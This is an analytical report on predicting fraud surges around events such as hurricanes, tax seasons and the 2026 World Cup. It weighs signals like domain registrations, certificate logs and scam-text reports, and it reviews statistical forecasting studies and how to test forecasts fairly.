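AI should make convincing local detail, such as the name of a flooded street or a nearby shelter, more common in messages, but the evidence from experiments and real emails conflicts. In experiments by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, AI wrote emails that each contained 17 to 50 names, places and organisations, but it invented most of them and took only one or two details from the target's own posts. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalisation was common in real phishing emails but often failed, leaving unfilled placeholders instead of a name or company. These mistakes did not decline during 2025.

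Local detail could even help potential victims, because someone who lives nearby would recognize an invented street name as a sign of fraud. To test the prediction, a security company could measure what share of the emails its customers reported after each disaster named a real place in the recipient's county.

The prediction with the most data behind it is that fraud will move to calls and chats, which leave no themed domain to detect. Besides the Reddit figures, Baker and Cartier cite a late-2025 increase of 500% in "callback" phishing, in which an email asks the recipient to phone a number. But AI does not seem to be driving that change yet, since only 4.9% of the AI-assisted emails they examined contained a malicious phone number, while 43.1% contained links.

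Forecasting from domains would be difficult even if scam messages still contained links. Lu and Butler checked 31,288 web addresses from the scams they studied against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security tools. Of these, 71% had never been submitted for analysis, and in 2025 the figure was 90%. Filters that read the text did better with parcel and toll scams than with conversational ones. All four AI models they tested had the most trouble with wrong-number messages, which usually begin like an ordinary text from a stranger.

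If the share of event-related fraud reports that mention a website fell from one hurricane season or tax season to the next while the number of reports held steady, domain counts would be losing their value as a warning.

### The only series that covers a season

Hoxhunt's monthly figures are the only published series that appears to link AI use to the time of year, and they cover just three months. Baker and Cartier describe the December jump as a holiday surge. They note that the most common lures suited the end of the year, including free gifts (18.6% of AI-assisted emails) and human resources messages about salaries and performance reviews (8.2%).

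The holiday season can't be the whole explanation, because the share was still 40% in January. A new set of AI-made templates may have gone on sale in December.

The percentages also don't show whether people received more phishing. If other phishing had stayed the same, a rise in AI's share from 4% to 56% would mean the total had more than doubled. If the total had stayed the same, AI-made emails would have replaced more than half of other phishing, much as coronavirus lures replaced other lures in 2020. A bank would need more staff in the first case but only better filters in the second.

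Hoxhunt could distinguish a holiday effect from the general spread of AI by publishing AI's share for every month of 2026 and the number of emails each figure is based on. If the share fell back to a few per cent by the summer and rises again this December, fraudsters are probably using AI more heavily around the holidays. If it stays near half all year, the first jump came at Christmas by coincidence.

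## The events compared, and which signals come first

Researchers have measured some event-themed surges much better than others, and they have seldom used the same method. The surge ratios in the table cover a whole kind of fraud, such as all phishing victims at one company, and aren't based on counts of messages that mention the event.

| Event | Date known in advance? | Lure known in advance? | Surge ratio | When domains or fraud appeared | Malicious share of themed domains | Evidence of AI use |
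|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | No | In outline: scarce goods, relief payments, fines | 2.2 for phishing victims at one company | Relief scams 2 to 52 days after announcements | 0.2% to 6% | None; the surge predates ChatGPT |
| US tax season | Yes | Mostly: refunds, tax forms, fake officials | Roughly 1.25 to 2.5 for reports | Domains from November, reports from January | 7% to 10%, including "suspicious" sites | Single calls, no count |
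| Hurricanes, floods, wildfires | Days ahead for hurricanes | Mostly: donations, aid, repairs | No figure | Domains from eight days before landfall, or hours after an evacuation alert; repair fraud for months or years | 24%, against 23% for all new domains on the same generous measure | 19 of 662 charity complaints in 2025 |
| US midterms, 2026 | Yes | Mostly: donations, merchandise, voter registration | No figure | Phishing from at least April | No figure | Many political adverts, no documented theft |
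| Holiday shopping | Yes | Mostly: fake shops, gift cards, charities | No figure | No monthly figures | No figure | 56% of reported workplace phishing in December 2025, but still 40% in January |
| World Cup, 2026 | Yes | Mostly: tickets, visas, streams | About 1.4 for fake tickets at one British bank | Domains ten months before the first match | 1.5% to 9% | No figure |

The largest measured rises in fraud come from card payments around earlier football tournaments. Fraud reached 3.6 times its usual share of spending before the 2024 Copa América, and about 4.4 times its earlier level by the end of the 2022 World Cup. Themed domains rose far more than fraud in 2020, multiplying by 48 while the number of phishing victims roughly doubled. A bank without its own figures could plan for up to about four times the usual amount of the fraud concerned, or somewhat more if sales also rise. This is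 a rough guide, because it rests on five figures from organisations with very different customers.

The lures are more alike than the events. Most offer money the victim is owed, demand money the victim supposedly owes, ask for help with a cause, or sell something scarce. The same kind of fake shop could offer face masks in 2020 and World Cup tickets in 2026.

The events differ most in timing. People register domains months before a tax deadline or a tournament, but within hours of a wildfire. Disaster fraud also lasts longest, because repairs take years. Knowing the date in advance hasn't led to better measurement. The midterms have no surge ratio, despite a known date, a list of likely lures and plenty of warnings.

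### Eight candidate signals

A useful leading indicator changes before fraud does and doesn't change much for other reasons. None of the eight candidates below does both well.

| Signal | What it measures | Lead time | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official calendars | Dates of deadlines, votes, matches and payments | Months or years, or days for a new relief payment | Everyone |
| News and searches | Public attention | About eight weeks in early 2020, hours for a wildfire | Everyone |
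| Domain registrations | New web addresses, whoever owns them | Usually days or weeks | Anyone with access to registry lists or a commercial feed |
| Certificate Transparency logs | Web addresses that obtain a security certificate | Probably shorter than for registrations | Everyone, almost at once |
| Criminal forums and channels | What criminals discuss and sell | None in 2020, when sales peaked after the victims did | Members, police and security companies |
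| Scam adverts | Paid promotion of fake shops and schemes | Unmeasured, probably hours or days | Advertising platforms, and the public in part |
| Texts forwarded to 7726 | Suspicious texts that got past filters | Unmeasured, and only for people who have yet to receive the text | Phone companies and their partners |
| Complaints | Frauds that victims recognise and report | None for the first victims | Agencies, with summaries for the public |

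### Calendars, news and searches

A calendar gives the timing of a surge but not its size. A forecaster using only a calendar could not have predicted the drop in tax-call fraud after the 2016 arrests or the jump in workplace tax phishing in 2026.

For unscheduled events, the news usually comes first. *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns* (Mia, Pritom and colleagues, 2025) found that people registered more than a thousand domains containing "Ukraine" or "Ukrainian" in the first week after Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and that registrations fell after the first month. In 2020, the press was reporting coronavirus scams by 30 January, about eight weeks before the surge in phishing victims that Bitaab and colleagues measured.

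News is also a better guide to fraud surges than an event's local effects. Bitaab and colleagues note that during the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, the security company Barracuda counted 700,000 emails asking for donations to fictitious organisations. Such appeals can work on people thousands of miles from the nearest case.

Most news stories produce no surge in fraud, and nobody has counted how many do. Search figures have an additional problem, because official warnings about a scam make people search for that scam. A forecaster should follow searches for the event itself, such as "tax refund", and exclude those that include "scam".

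### How much notice a domain registration gives

The organisation that runs a domain ending such as .com, called a registry, keeps a list of the domains under it. ICANN gives researchers daily copies of the lists for generic endings, but Lloyd's search of those lists left out national endings. That is a serious gap for European events, since Germany's .de was among the three most common endings on the war-themed sites.

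*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* provides the longest record of what happens after phishing domains are registered, covering 690,502 domains between July 2021 and October 2024. The researchers found registration dates for about three-quarters of them and compared those with the dates when blocklists added the domains. The median gap was 16.3 days for domains that criminals registered themselves. Medians by imitated brand ranged from 1.4 days for the US Postal Service to 440 days for Microsoft, partly because hacked websites made up almost half of the Microsoft group. A hacked site's registration date is unrelated to when the attack began, so only the criminals' own registrations can give a lead time.

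The study estimated that maliciously registered domains made up 66.1% of the total. It counted a domain as maliciously registered if its name contained or resembled a brand, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names. It treated names without English words as random, so the count could include ordinary German or Turkish businesses whose websites criminals had hacked. In a sample of 1,000, the researchers found malicious content on archived copies of only 12.9%, but most of the rest had no archived copy.

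Newer data suggest a longer gap. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million domains that at least five security tools had flagged and that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Among domains that attackers had probably created, the median age at first detection was 60 days. About 30% were less than a week old, and 7.4% were less than a day old. The sample included malware as well as phishing, which may explain some of the difference from 16.3 days.

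Both figures probably overstate the notice a bank would get, because they count up to the day a security tool detected the domain, and victims may visit it earlier. Neither study can show whether criminals waited to use the domains or the tools were slow to detect them. The difference matters to a forecaster because a domain registered in June and used after a September hurricane gives three months' notice only if the forecaster could have guessed its purpose.

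The domain name often doesn't help, since only 36% of the domains in the longer study and 8.4% of those in Mashood and Nabeel's contained a brand name. Even 8.4% may be too high, because Mashood and Nabeel identified Logitech, the second most imitated brand in their study, by the letters "logi", which also appear in every address containing "login".

Batches of registrations might be a better clue, because they don't depend on a theme. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of attackers' domains belonged to a group of at least five that shared a registrar (the company that sells the name) and a registration date. But a large registrar may sell five domains to five unconnected criminals on the same day. The longer study also required similar names, and only 7.9% of its domains belonged to such groups.

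Finding a domain after a blocklist has added it is still somewhat useful, because phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, and domains that misspelled brand names for 23 days.

### Certificate Transparency logs

A website needs a certificate, a digital file, so that browsers can encrypt the connection and check that the site controls its address. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs, which accept additions but no deletions. This system, called Certificate Transparency, lets anyone watch new web addresses appear. The logs can also reveal subdomains, which a registry's list doesn't include, such as a bank's name placed in front of an unrelated domain.

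Certificate transparency logs catch some short-lived sites that the registries' daily lists miss. *DarkDNS* (2024) compared the two sources over three months and found at least 68,042 new domains, about 1% of those seen in the logs, that never appeared in a daily list. More than half of these disappeared within six hours.

The logs also showed an early rise in 2020. Bitaab and colleagues found that certificates for coronavirus-related addresses began to increase that February, while registrations rose sharply in early March. Some of the February certificates probably belonged to hospitals and public agencies adding coronavirus pages to existing sites. Bitaab and colleagues also counted far fewer certificates than domains (17,699 against 467,323), though the certificate count came from a single log. Many people who register a domain never build a site, so a certificate is a stronger sign that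 someone intends to use the domain.

A site's certificate is weak evidence of whether its owner is honest. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing sites under Denmark's .dk ending with legitimate ones and found no single feature that reliably separated them. Phishing sites differed from popular sites but closely resembled obscure ones. The study also found certificates for only 35.4% of 762 phishing domains, perhaps because the search service it used had incomplete records.

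The logs are more useful as a list of sites to inspect. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on a live feed of the logs from 1 to 28 October 2026. Of 21.7 million domains, 552,809 had a working website. The system opened each site, clicked through its pages, filled in forms with invented details and checked its claims on the web. It flagged 4,054 sites, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 as scams.

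They also checked a random sample of 2,000 sites that the system had passed and found one scam. That implies the system missed about 270 scams and had a recall of 94%. But this estimate rests on a single case, and the true recall could be as low as 73%.

Only 62 of the confirmed sites were charity scams, and 152 impersonated government agencies. These counts could serve as a baseline. If the same system ran for the four weeks after a major hurricane and found 200 charity scams, the surge ratio would be about three, and the ratio would not depend on victims' reports.

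Four widely used browser protection tools together recognised 27.5% of these sites at the time Kaur and colleagues' system found them. The tools caught 61% of the sites that stole passwords but only 17% of the others, and no single tool caught more than about 16% of the charity scams. Fake donation pages and shops often take a payment without asking for a password, so the tools are weakest against much of the fraud that events attract.

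### Ten thousand themed domains

If an event produced 10,000 themed domains and ICANN's pandemic rates applied, 180 would show strong evidence of phishing or malware, and 610 would have at least one report against them. A bank that blocked all 10,000 would block 9,390 with no report against them, though some of those could be fake shops, which ICANN did not look for.

Matching screenshots and favicons (the small icons on browser tabs) can also narrow the list, because they are the same on every copy when a scammer puts one site at many addresses. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing and legitimate pages, 32.67% of phishing pages and 2.07% of legitimate ones had the same screenshot and favicon as a page on another domain. When the page's code also had to match, the figures fell to 0.36% and zero.

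The table applies these rates, and two from Kaur and colleagues' laboratory tests, to the 180 fraudulent and 9,820 other domains. It assumes that every domain has a working site.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Frauds caught, of 180 | False alarms, of 9,820 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any themed name | 180 | 9,820 | 1.8% | 100% |
| Software that reads only the web address | 34 | About 3,600 | 0.9% | 19% |
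| Same screenshot and icon as another site | 59 | 203 | 22% | 33% |
| Same screenshot, icon and page code | Fewer than 1 | 0, but possibly 2 | Unclear | 0.4% |
| AI system that investigates the site | 176 | About 310 | 36% | 98% |

Software that classifies sites by their address would do worse than picking domains at random, because in the test it flagged legitimate sites more often than scams. Matching the screenshot and icon raises precision twelvefold but misses two-thirds of the frauds. Adding the page code removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses nearly all the frauds. False alarms may not fall to zero, since a rule with none among 16,235 legitimate pages could still produce one or two among 9,820. With 610 fraudulent domains instead of 180, the screenshot-and-icon rule would reach a precision of 51%.

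The AI system appears to avoid the trade-off, but its precision depends on which legitimate sites it screens. The test used legitimate sites that resembled the scams, such as real lenders beside fake ones, and the system wrongly flagged 3% of them. In the October run, it wrongly flagged only 12 of more than 500,000 legitimate sites, but most of those probably looked nothing like a scam. After a disaster, genuine relief appeals would resemble the fake ones, so the 36% may be more realistic.

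Waiting for better evidence also shortens the lead time. A bank can check a domain name on the day someone registers it, but it can't compare screenshots until two copies of a site exist, or investigate a site before it opens. The investigation itself is quick. The system would get through 10,000 sites in about five hours at the median of 44 seconds a site, with 24 investigations running at once as in October. *PhishLang* (2024), an earlier system that scanned the same kind of feed, took a median of nine minutes to reach a verdict.

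All these recall figures cover only fraud that uses the theme. At the financial company that Bitaab and colleagues studied, only 0.51% of phishing sites did. At that rate, the 180 themed sites would accompany about 35,000 others that theme keywords could not catch. The themed share would be much higher for a tax agency or a ticket seller, because their names are themselves the theme.

### Sorting sites without known examples

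Software usually learns to recognise fraud from labelled examples, which don't exist in the first days of a new event. Mia and colleagues tried to group war-themed websites without them, using features such as the length of a site's name, the size of its home page and its number of links. They ran four clustering programs, which sort similar items into groups, and assigned each site to a group by a vote across the four results.

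The programs divided the sites into three groups. IPQS, a commercial reputation service, rated 67.5% of the 388 sites in one group as malicious, compared with 11.6% and 19.8% in the others. Blocking that group would have caught 262 of the 510 sites that IPQS rated as malicious (51% recall). Blocking every working war-themed site would have had a precision of only 24%.

The fraud rate in that group was probably much lower than 67.5%. IPQS marked most of its sites only as "suspicious" and none as phishing. About nine in ten had a single page, and their average home page was about a hundredth the size of the average in the largest group, so the programs may mainly have separated unfinished websites from finished ones. The researchers looked at 50 sites from each group and found 11 scams in the suspect group (including fake donation appeals), two in another group and apparently none in the third.

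Those small samples still suggest that the method could save work. If they are representative, the suspect group contained about 85 of roughly 108 scams. An analyst who checked only that group, 18% of the sites, would have found nearly four-fifths of the scams.

But the study doesn't show that the method works early enough. The researchers gathered website names from the first five months of the war but analysed the sites in 2024, when only 2,118 of 18,321 were still working. Many of the frauds had probably gone by then. Someone would have to repeat the test in the first week of a new event. They could not rely on VirusTotal to check the results, because even after two years it had no record of two-thirds of the sites.

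### Criminal forums and scam adverts

The only measurement from the events above suggests that criminals do not discuss a theme much before using it. Bitaab and colleagues read 144 coronavirus-related threads on two large hacking forums from late January to early May 2020. Only 0.7% of the discussion, about one thread, concerned phishing. More than half concerned accounts, often stolen ones for sale, and these account threads peaked on 15 April, after the number of phishing victims had peaked.

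The researchers suspect that attackers were selling what they had just stolen. That is possible, but most of the accounts were for games, private networks and video sites, while the victims the researchers had counted were customers of a financial company. Searching for coronavirus words would also have missed anyone planning ordinary phishing. Private messaging channels may give earlier warning, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they miss there.

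Scam adverts are even less well documented. An advertising platform can see the advertiser's account, payment details and chosen audience before the advert runs, so it could stop some frauds before the first victim. Outsiders can search the advert archives that some platforms publish, but only after the adverts start running. The site an advert links to may also show reviewers a harmless page. Lloyd had confirmation that a few pandemic-themed sites showed their malicious content only in certain countries or on mobile phones.

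Nobody appears to have published weekly counts of scam adverts around an event. A platform could do so by reporting how many donation adverts it reviewed, and how many it removed, in each of the ten weeks before and after a hurricane. Without the number reviewed, a stricter review would look like a surge in fraud.

### Texts forwarded to 7726

British mobile customers can report a suspicious text by forwarding it to 7726. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) analysed 1.35 million reports that one phone company received between March and July 2024. Of the 530,555 different texts, an AI model and keywords classed 40% as scams and 35% as spam, meaning unwanted but honest marketing. Another 23% contained links that the researchers could not classify. A rise in the total number of 7726 reports may therefore reflect either a retailer's sale or a wave of fraud.

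The company received between 58,000 and 80,000 text reports a week. The highest total, 20% above average, came in the week that began on 4 July, the day of the UK general election. The number of distinct texts that week was slightly below average, so people were reporting the same messages more often. The study has no election category, so it is unclear whether politics had anything to do with the increase. Reports were below average around 5 April, when the British tax year ends.

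Monitoring domains would also miss at least half of the scam texts that reached customers, because those texts contained no link. Of the texts classed as scams, 78% had no link, but that share is too high because the researchers generally counted a text with a link as a scam only if a security tool had flagged the link. If all the unclassified texts were scams too, the share would be 50%.

The domains that Agarwal and colleagues studied had a median lifetime of 118 days, or 123 days for those used to impersonate the government. Oest and colleagues measured 21 hours between an average attack's first and last victims. The two findings are compatible because a domain can stay in internet records long after its fake page has gone, and because some of the 5,854 domains, including one first seen in 2014, had probably expired and been registered by new owners.

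Phone numbers may be more useful to a forecaster. The median number stayed active for 48 days after someone used it to send a scam, and scammers had used 490 numbers to send both "wrong number" texts and messages from a supposed son or daughter in trouble. A number reported for one lure could therefore turn up with another a few weeks later, and a company that blocked it would not need to predict the next lure.

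The study covered only one company's customers, and at the time iPhone users could not report to it with a single tap. Messages sent through Apple's iMessage or its Android counterpart, RCS, also bypass phone companies' filters. If fraudsters moved to those services, 7726 reports could fall while fraud rose.

### Complaints

Complaints arrive after the fraud and rise with publicity, so they are the weakest warning for the event that produced them, but they are more useful for the next one. Kaur and colleagues trained their system on 728 scam websites that Americans had reported to the Better Business Bureau in June and early July 2026. Three months later, the system found scams in 10 categories absent from its training data, including the 62 fake charities.

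## Statistical forecasts of attack counts

To test whether a signal such as a jump in themed domains makes predictions more accurate, a forecaster predicts the number of attacks from past counts alone, predicts it again with the signal added, and compares the errors. Researchers ran such comparisons in 2017 and 2018 for ransomware, malware and malicious emails. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of event-driven fraud and scored it on events the forecaster had not already seen.

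### From last year's count to ARIMAX

The simplest forecast for a seasonal fraud is the count from the same week last year, adjusted for growth. If a phone company blocked 800 tax-themed texts in the second week of April last year, and its blocked texts this February and March ran 25% above the year before, the forecast for the same week this April is 800 × 1.25 = 1,000. In Lu and Butler's Reddit collection, reports of fake account and payment notices rose from 2,411 in 2021 to 30,177 in 2025, so forecasts without the growth adjustment would have been much too low on average.

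A yearly comparison ignores what happened last week. Autoregressive models use recent counts, and the best-known family is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average):

y(t) = c + Σ αᵢ y(t−i) + Σ βⱼ e(t−j) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the count in week t, and c is a constant. The first sum covers the previous p weeks, and each αᵢ sets how much of an earlier count carries over. The second sum covers the last q forecast errors, written e, and each βⱼ sets how strongly the model corrects for one of them. This week's error, e(t), isn't known in advance, so the forecaster assumes it will be zero. If the counts have a trend, the forecaster first replaces them with the changes from week to week, and d is the number of times they do this. An ARIMA(1,0,0) model therefore uses only last week's count.

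ARIMAX adds outside signals:

y(t) = c + Σ αᵢ y(t−i) + Σ βⱼ e(t−j) + Σ γₖ xₖ(t) + e(t)

Each xₖ(t) is the value of one signal, such as the number of themed domains, and γₖ is the number of extra attacks to expect for each unit of that signal. Next week's signal isn't known when the forecast is made, so in practice xₖ(t) has to be an earlier value, such as last week's domain registrations.

### A signal that helps and then misleads

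In this invented example, a charity regulator forecasts next week's number of reports of fake donation appeals. Both models use c = 40 and α = 0.6, so after an ordinary week of 100 reports they predict 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 100. The ARIMAX model also adds 0.2 reports for each disaster-themed domain above the usual number in the previous week.

| Week | Extra domains, previous week | Actual reports | ARIMA forecast (error) | ARIMAX forecast (error) |
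|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 105 | 100 (5) | 100 (5) |
| 2 | 400 | 190 | 103 (87) | 183 (7) |
| 3 | 100 | 170 | 154 (16) | 174 (4) |
| 4 | 0 | 140 | 142 (2) | 142 (2) |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 124 (4) | 124 (4) |
| 6 | 600 | 110 | 112 (2) | 232 (122) |

A storm hits before week 2, and domain registrations provide a warning that past counts could not. Before week 6, speculators register domains for a second storm, which then misses the coast. Over the first five weeks, the average error is 4.4 reports for ARIMAX, which uses the registrations as well as past counts, and 22.8 for ARIMA, which uses past counts alone. Over all six weeks, the average error is 24.0 for ARIMAX and 19.3 for ARIMA, so adding the registrations made the forecasts worse overall.

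How well ARIMAX appears to perform depends on which events fall in the test period, and a test that ended after week 5 would have made it look very successful. The choice of model also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The regulator might still prefer ARIMAX, because a week of idle staff may do less harm than a missed surge.

### Ransomware, hacker forums and military malware

*RAPTOR* (Quinkert, Holz and colleagues, 2018) tested domain registrations as an outside signal for forecasting the activity of Cerber, then one of the most common kinds of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Cerber's operators kept registering new domains for their payment pages, which left patterns in the names and registration details. The researchers used these patterns to pick out 2,126 likely Cerber domains among new .top addresses between August 2016 and May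 2017. About 18% later appeared on public lists of Cerber domains. The true share was higher, since the researchers also visited the candidates and found 27 working Cerber sites that nobody had listed.

Domains were listed an average of 26 days after they were registered, which is enough time for registrations to inform a forecast. The researchers predicted how many Cerber domains would be listed on each of the next seven days, fitting their models to the first 60% of the period and testing them on the rest. ARIMAX was wrong by an average of 1.66 domains a day, compared with 1.81 for ARIMA and 2.05 for a rolling average of past counts, so the signal cut ARIMA's error by about 8%.

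Quinkert and colleagues also divided each error by the average change from one day to the next. A result below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than assuming that each day will repeat the one before. ARIMA scored 0.98 and ARIMAX 0.90. The comparison is demanding because the models forecast up to a week ahead, while the simple rule uses the previous day's count. But the researchers also searched for the model settings with the best scores, and if that search included the test period, the real gain was smaller. A more elaborate model, built to switch between quiet and busy periods, did worse than the rolling average, probably because Cerber's behaviour changed sharply in early 2017.

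Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, tried a less direct signal, the mood on hacking forums. They used three programs to rate 432,060 posts from 113 forums as positive or negative, and added each forum's seven-day average rating to an ARIMAX model. They forecast three kinds of attack on two US defence companies: malware on staff computers, visits to malicious websites, and malicious emails. They trained the models on data up to May 2017, then forecast later months one at a time.

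A warning counted as correct if an attack happened within roughly one to two days of the predicted time. The researchers combined precision P and recall R into a single score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. They compared forecasts for two companies and three kinds of attack in each of the seven months from July 2017 to January 2018, which gave 42 comparisons. A forum signal did best in 15, and models that used only past attacks, or past attacks and the day of the week, did best in 23.

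Even the 15 wins overstate how useful the forum signals were. In two of them, a model without the forum signal had the same score to two decimal places. The researchers also compared signals from many forums with only a few alternatives, and the winning forum usually changed from month to month. A company that had to choose one forum in advance would have done worse. Some important forums went offline towards the end of 2017.

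The models failed to predict the largest surge. One company received 426 malicious emails in November 2017, six times as many as in October. The best model issued 104 warnings that month and caught 16% of the emails. It issued 103 warnings in January 2018, when only 10 emails arrived. It predicted a roughly ordinary month both times because past counts gave no sign that November would be different.

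Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018), in *Malware in the future*, had the longest record, with 9,302 malware reports from 366 weeks, all verified by analysts who protect US military networks. Their Bayesian state-space model assumes that a hidden rate of attacks drifts from week to week and that each count is a noisy measurement of that rate. Many models for counts assume that the variance equals the mean, but here it was 15 times the mean. The average was about 25 reports a week, and the standard deviation was about 20 instead of the 5 that assumption implies. Forecast ranges based on the usual assumption would have been far too narrow.

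The state-space model's one-week-ahead forecasts had an average error of 5.43 reports, compared with 8.67 for a model based on last week's count. In the eight weeks with the most intense bursts, the errors were about 25 and 38. The improvement is probably overstated, because Bakdash and colleagues measured the errors on the same weeks they had used to fit the model and left tests on unseen weeks to later research. They also found that annual counts had risen closely with the provider's number of customers, so some of the growth in reported attacks came from monitoring more computers.

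### What became of the CAUSE programme

In 2016, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a much larger attempt called the Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE). IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* lists BAE Systems, Leidos and Charles River Analytics among the main contractors. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute also took part, according to its *Learning to Predict Cyber Attacks*.

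*RAPTOR* was part of this work, since it carries the same contract number as the institute's CAUSE project. The forum study probably was too, since its researchers worked at the institute with IARPA funding, although they do not name the programme. The malware study was separate, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory.

The plan in IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) is still a useful model for testing forecasts. Each team had to send IARPA automatic warnings, each with a time stamp, a probability and details of the expected attack. Government staff would then compare the warnings with actual security incidents.

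| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average notice before the victim reported the attack | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| Average notice before the attack itself | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Attacks with a warning (recall) | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| False warnings | Under 50% | Under 20% | Under 10% |

IARPA measured notice of the attack and notice of the victim's report separately, because a warning can come before the report but after the attack. In its example, a team sends a warning on 6 August about an attack that happened on 4 August and that the victim reports on 10 August. The team gets credit for four days' notice of the report and none for the attack. Fraud forecasters need the same distinction, because a bank can predict next week's complaints very well from frauds that have already happened.

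Robert Rahmer, who managed CAUSE, told Daly (2019) in February that the main research would end that March. That was at most 39 months after it began, although the 2015 plan had allowed 42. He said the volume and mood of social media posts had shown promise but were "weak signals individually", and that teams were still working out how to combine them. Scoring was harder than expected because security staff decided for themselves what to record as an attack and how to classify it.

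Rahmer said that IARPA would report its final analysis when the research ended, but no such report appears to be public. IARPA's current page describes the programme's aims but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether any team met the targets.

### Forecasts since 2020

The most relevant recent work is *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026). It used language models to convert news articles and podcast transcripts into numerical summaries, then trained a classifier to estimate whether a given organisation would suffer a security incident in the next 30 days. The data included more than 15,700 past incidents.

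The measure of accuracy was ROC AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to an organisation that is about to have an incident than to one that isn't. Guessing would score 50%. Forecasts using news alone scored 71.4%, and those using technical weaknesses in the organisations' networks, the usual basis for such forecasts, scored 77.5%. Combining the two raised the score to 81.3%, so the news added information that the technical data lacked. The gain was clearest for attacks motivated by protest, so it may not carry over to fraud, which is motivated by money.

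A yes-or-no forecast for one organisation is also a different task from predicting how many people will receive fake refund texts. Inaccurate dates would be another problem. Fesenko and colleagues corrected the dates of 4,700 incidents by a median of 25 days, often because the database had used the date of a news article. Errors of that size are tolerable in a 30-day forecast but would blur a one-week surge.

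Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, used ARIMAX to forecast how often people would mention or exploit particular software flaws, with each flaw's severity as the outside signal. With only 10 to 30 days of counts, the models sometimes predicted negative numbers, and the forecast ranges could span several orders of magnitude. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy concluded that ARIMA usually needs 50 to 100 observations, and that over very short periods even a rolling average does better.

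This is discouraging for fraud around events, where data are at least as scarce. Agarwal and colleagues' record of scam texts in Britain has only about 18 weekly totals. Ma and colleagues' American scam reports cover about 90 weeks but only one full tax season.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had more success with simple curves. Once interest in a flaw had peaked, they fitted an exponential decay, y(t) = a·e^(−bt) + c, in which the count falls quickly at first and then levels off at c. A similar curve might describe how registrations of wildfire-related domains fade after a fire. The curve can't predict the next fire, and forecasters can use it only once they know the peak has passed.

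Other recent studies address different questions. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) applies methods from finance to minute-by-minute data to predict when alerts on a computer network will escalate. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025) adapts epidemic equations to describe how a scam might spread, persist or decline in a population.

Adeniya came closest to forecasting a shopping season, by fitting ARIMA to the severity of attacks on online shops. The software selected ARIMA(0,0,0), which has only a constant and an error term. This model predicts the same value for every period, so it cannot forecast a holiday peak.

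### Why a good forecast can look wrong

Predictable events such as tax season are infrequent, so it can take years to tell which forecasting method is better. If two methods are equally good, one named in advance has a 1 in 8 chance of winning three tax seasons in a row. Its chance of winning five in a row is only about 3%, but that test takes five years. Testing the methods at ten banks in one season provides less evidence than ten seasons would, because a large campaign or a police raid affects all the banks at once.

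The rules for counting fraud can also change partway through a data series. When the FTC simplified its complaint form in 2020, complaints jumped, so a correct forecast of no change in fraud would have looked wrong. A model fitted to data from before and after the change could treat the jump as a trend and predict another increase.

Quinkert and colleagues acknowledge that ransomware developers could escape their method by varying domain names and registration details. Fraudsters who learned that banks watch new domains could buy old ones, and the model would still forecast few attacks because registrations were low. Signals can also fail without evasion. Bakdash and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches and became inaccurate after Google changed its search suggestions and the media covered flu more heavily.

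Finally, a forecast can lead a bank to prevent some of the fraud it predicts. Suppose a bank expects 300 fraudulent donations after a hurricane, adds staff, and sees 150. The forecast may have been double the correct number, or the extra staff may have stopped half the fraud, and the total alone doesn't show which. The bank can reduce this problem by forecasting attempted fraud, including the payments it stops, instead of losses. If it has too few extra staff to cover every region, it could also choose at random which regions get them first. The other regions would then show roughly how much fraud to expect without the extra staff.

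### A fair test

A fair test needs forecasts that nobody can change after the event. One precedent is the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which ended in June 2023. Its participants answered more than three dozen questions about cybersecurity, and Lawfare published the full results. Questions about fraud surges could use the same format.

For the 2027 tax season, each team would forecast the weekly number of BBB Scam Tracker reports about IRS impersonation from January to April, with an 80% range for each week, and give its forecasts to an independent scorer by 31 December 2026. The scorer would fix the keywords and the rules for removing duplicates before the season. To keep the forecasts from helping criminals, teams could at first publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the forecasts in May.

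The scorer would compare every model with two baselines: last year's count adjusted for growth, and ARIMA without outside signals. If a model beat last year's count but not ARIMA, that would show that recent counts are useful, but not that the model's outside signal is. Teams would have to report every model they entered, so that nobody could test signals from a hundred forums and report only the best one. If the 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 14 of the 17 weekly counts should fall inside them. If all 17 do, the ranges may be too wide to help with scheduling staff.

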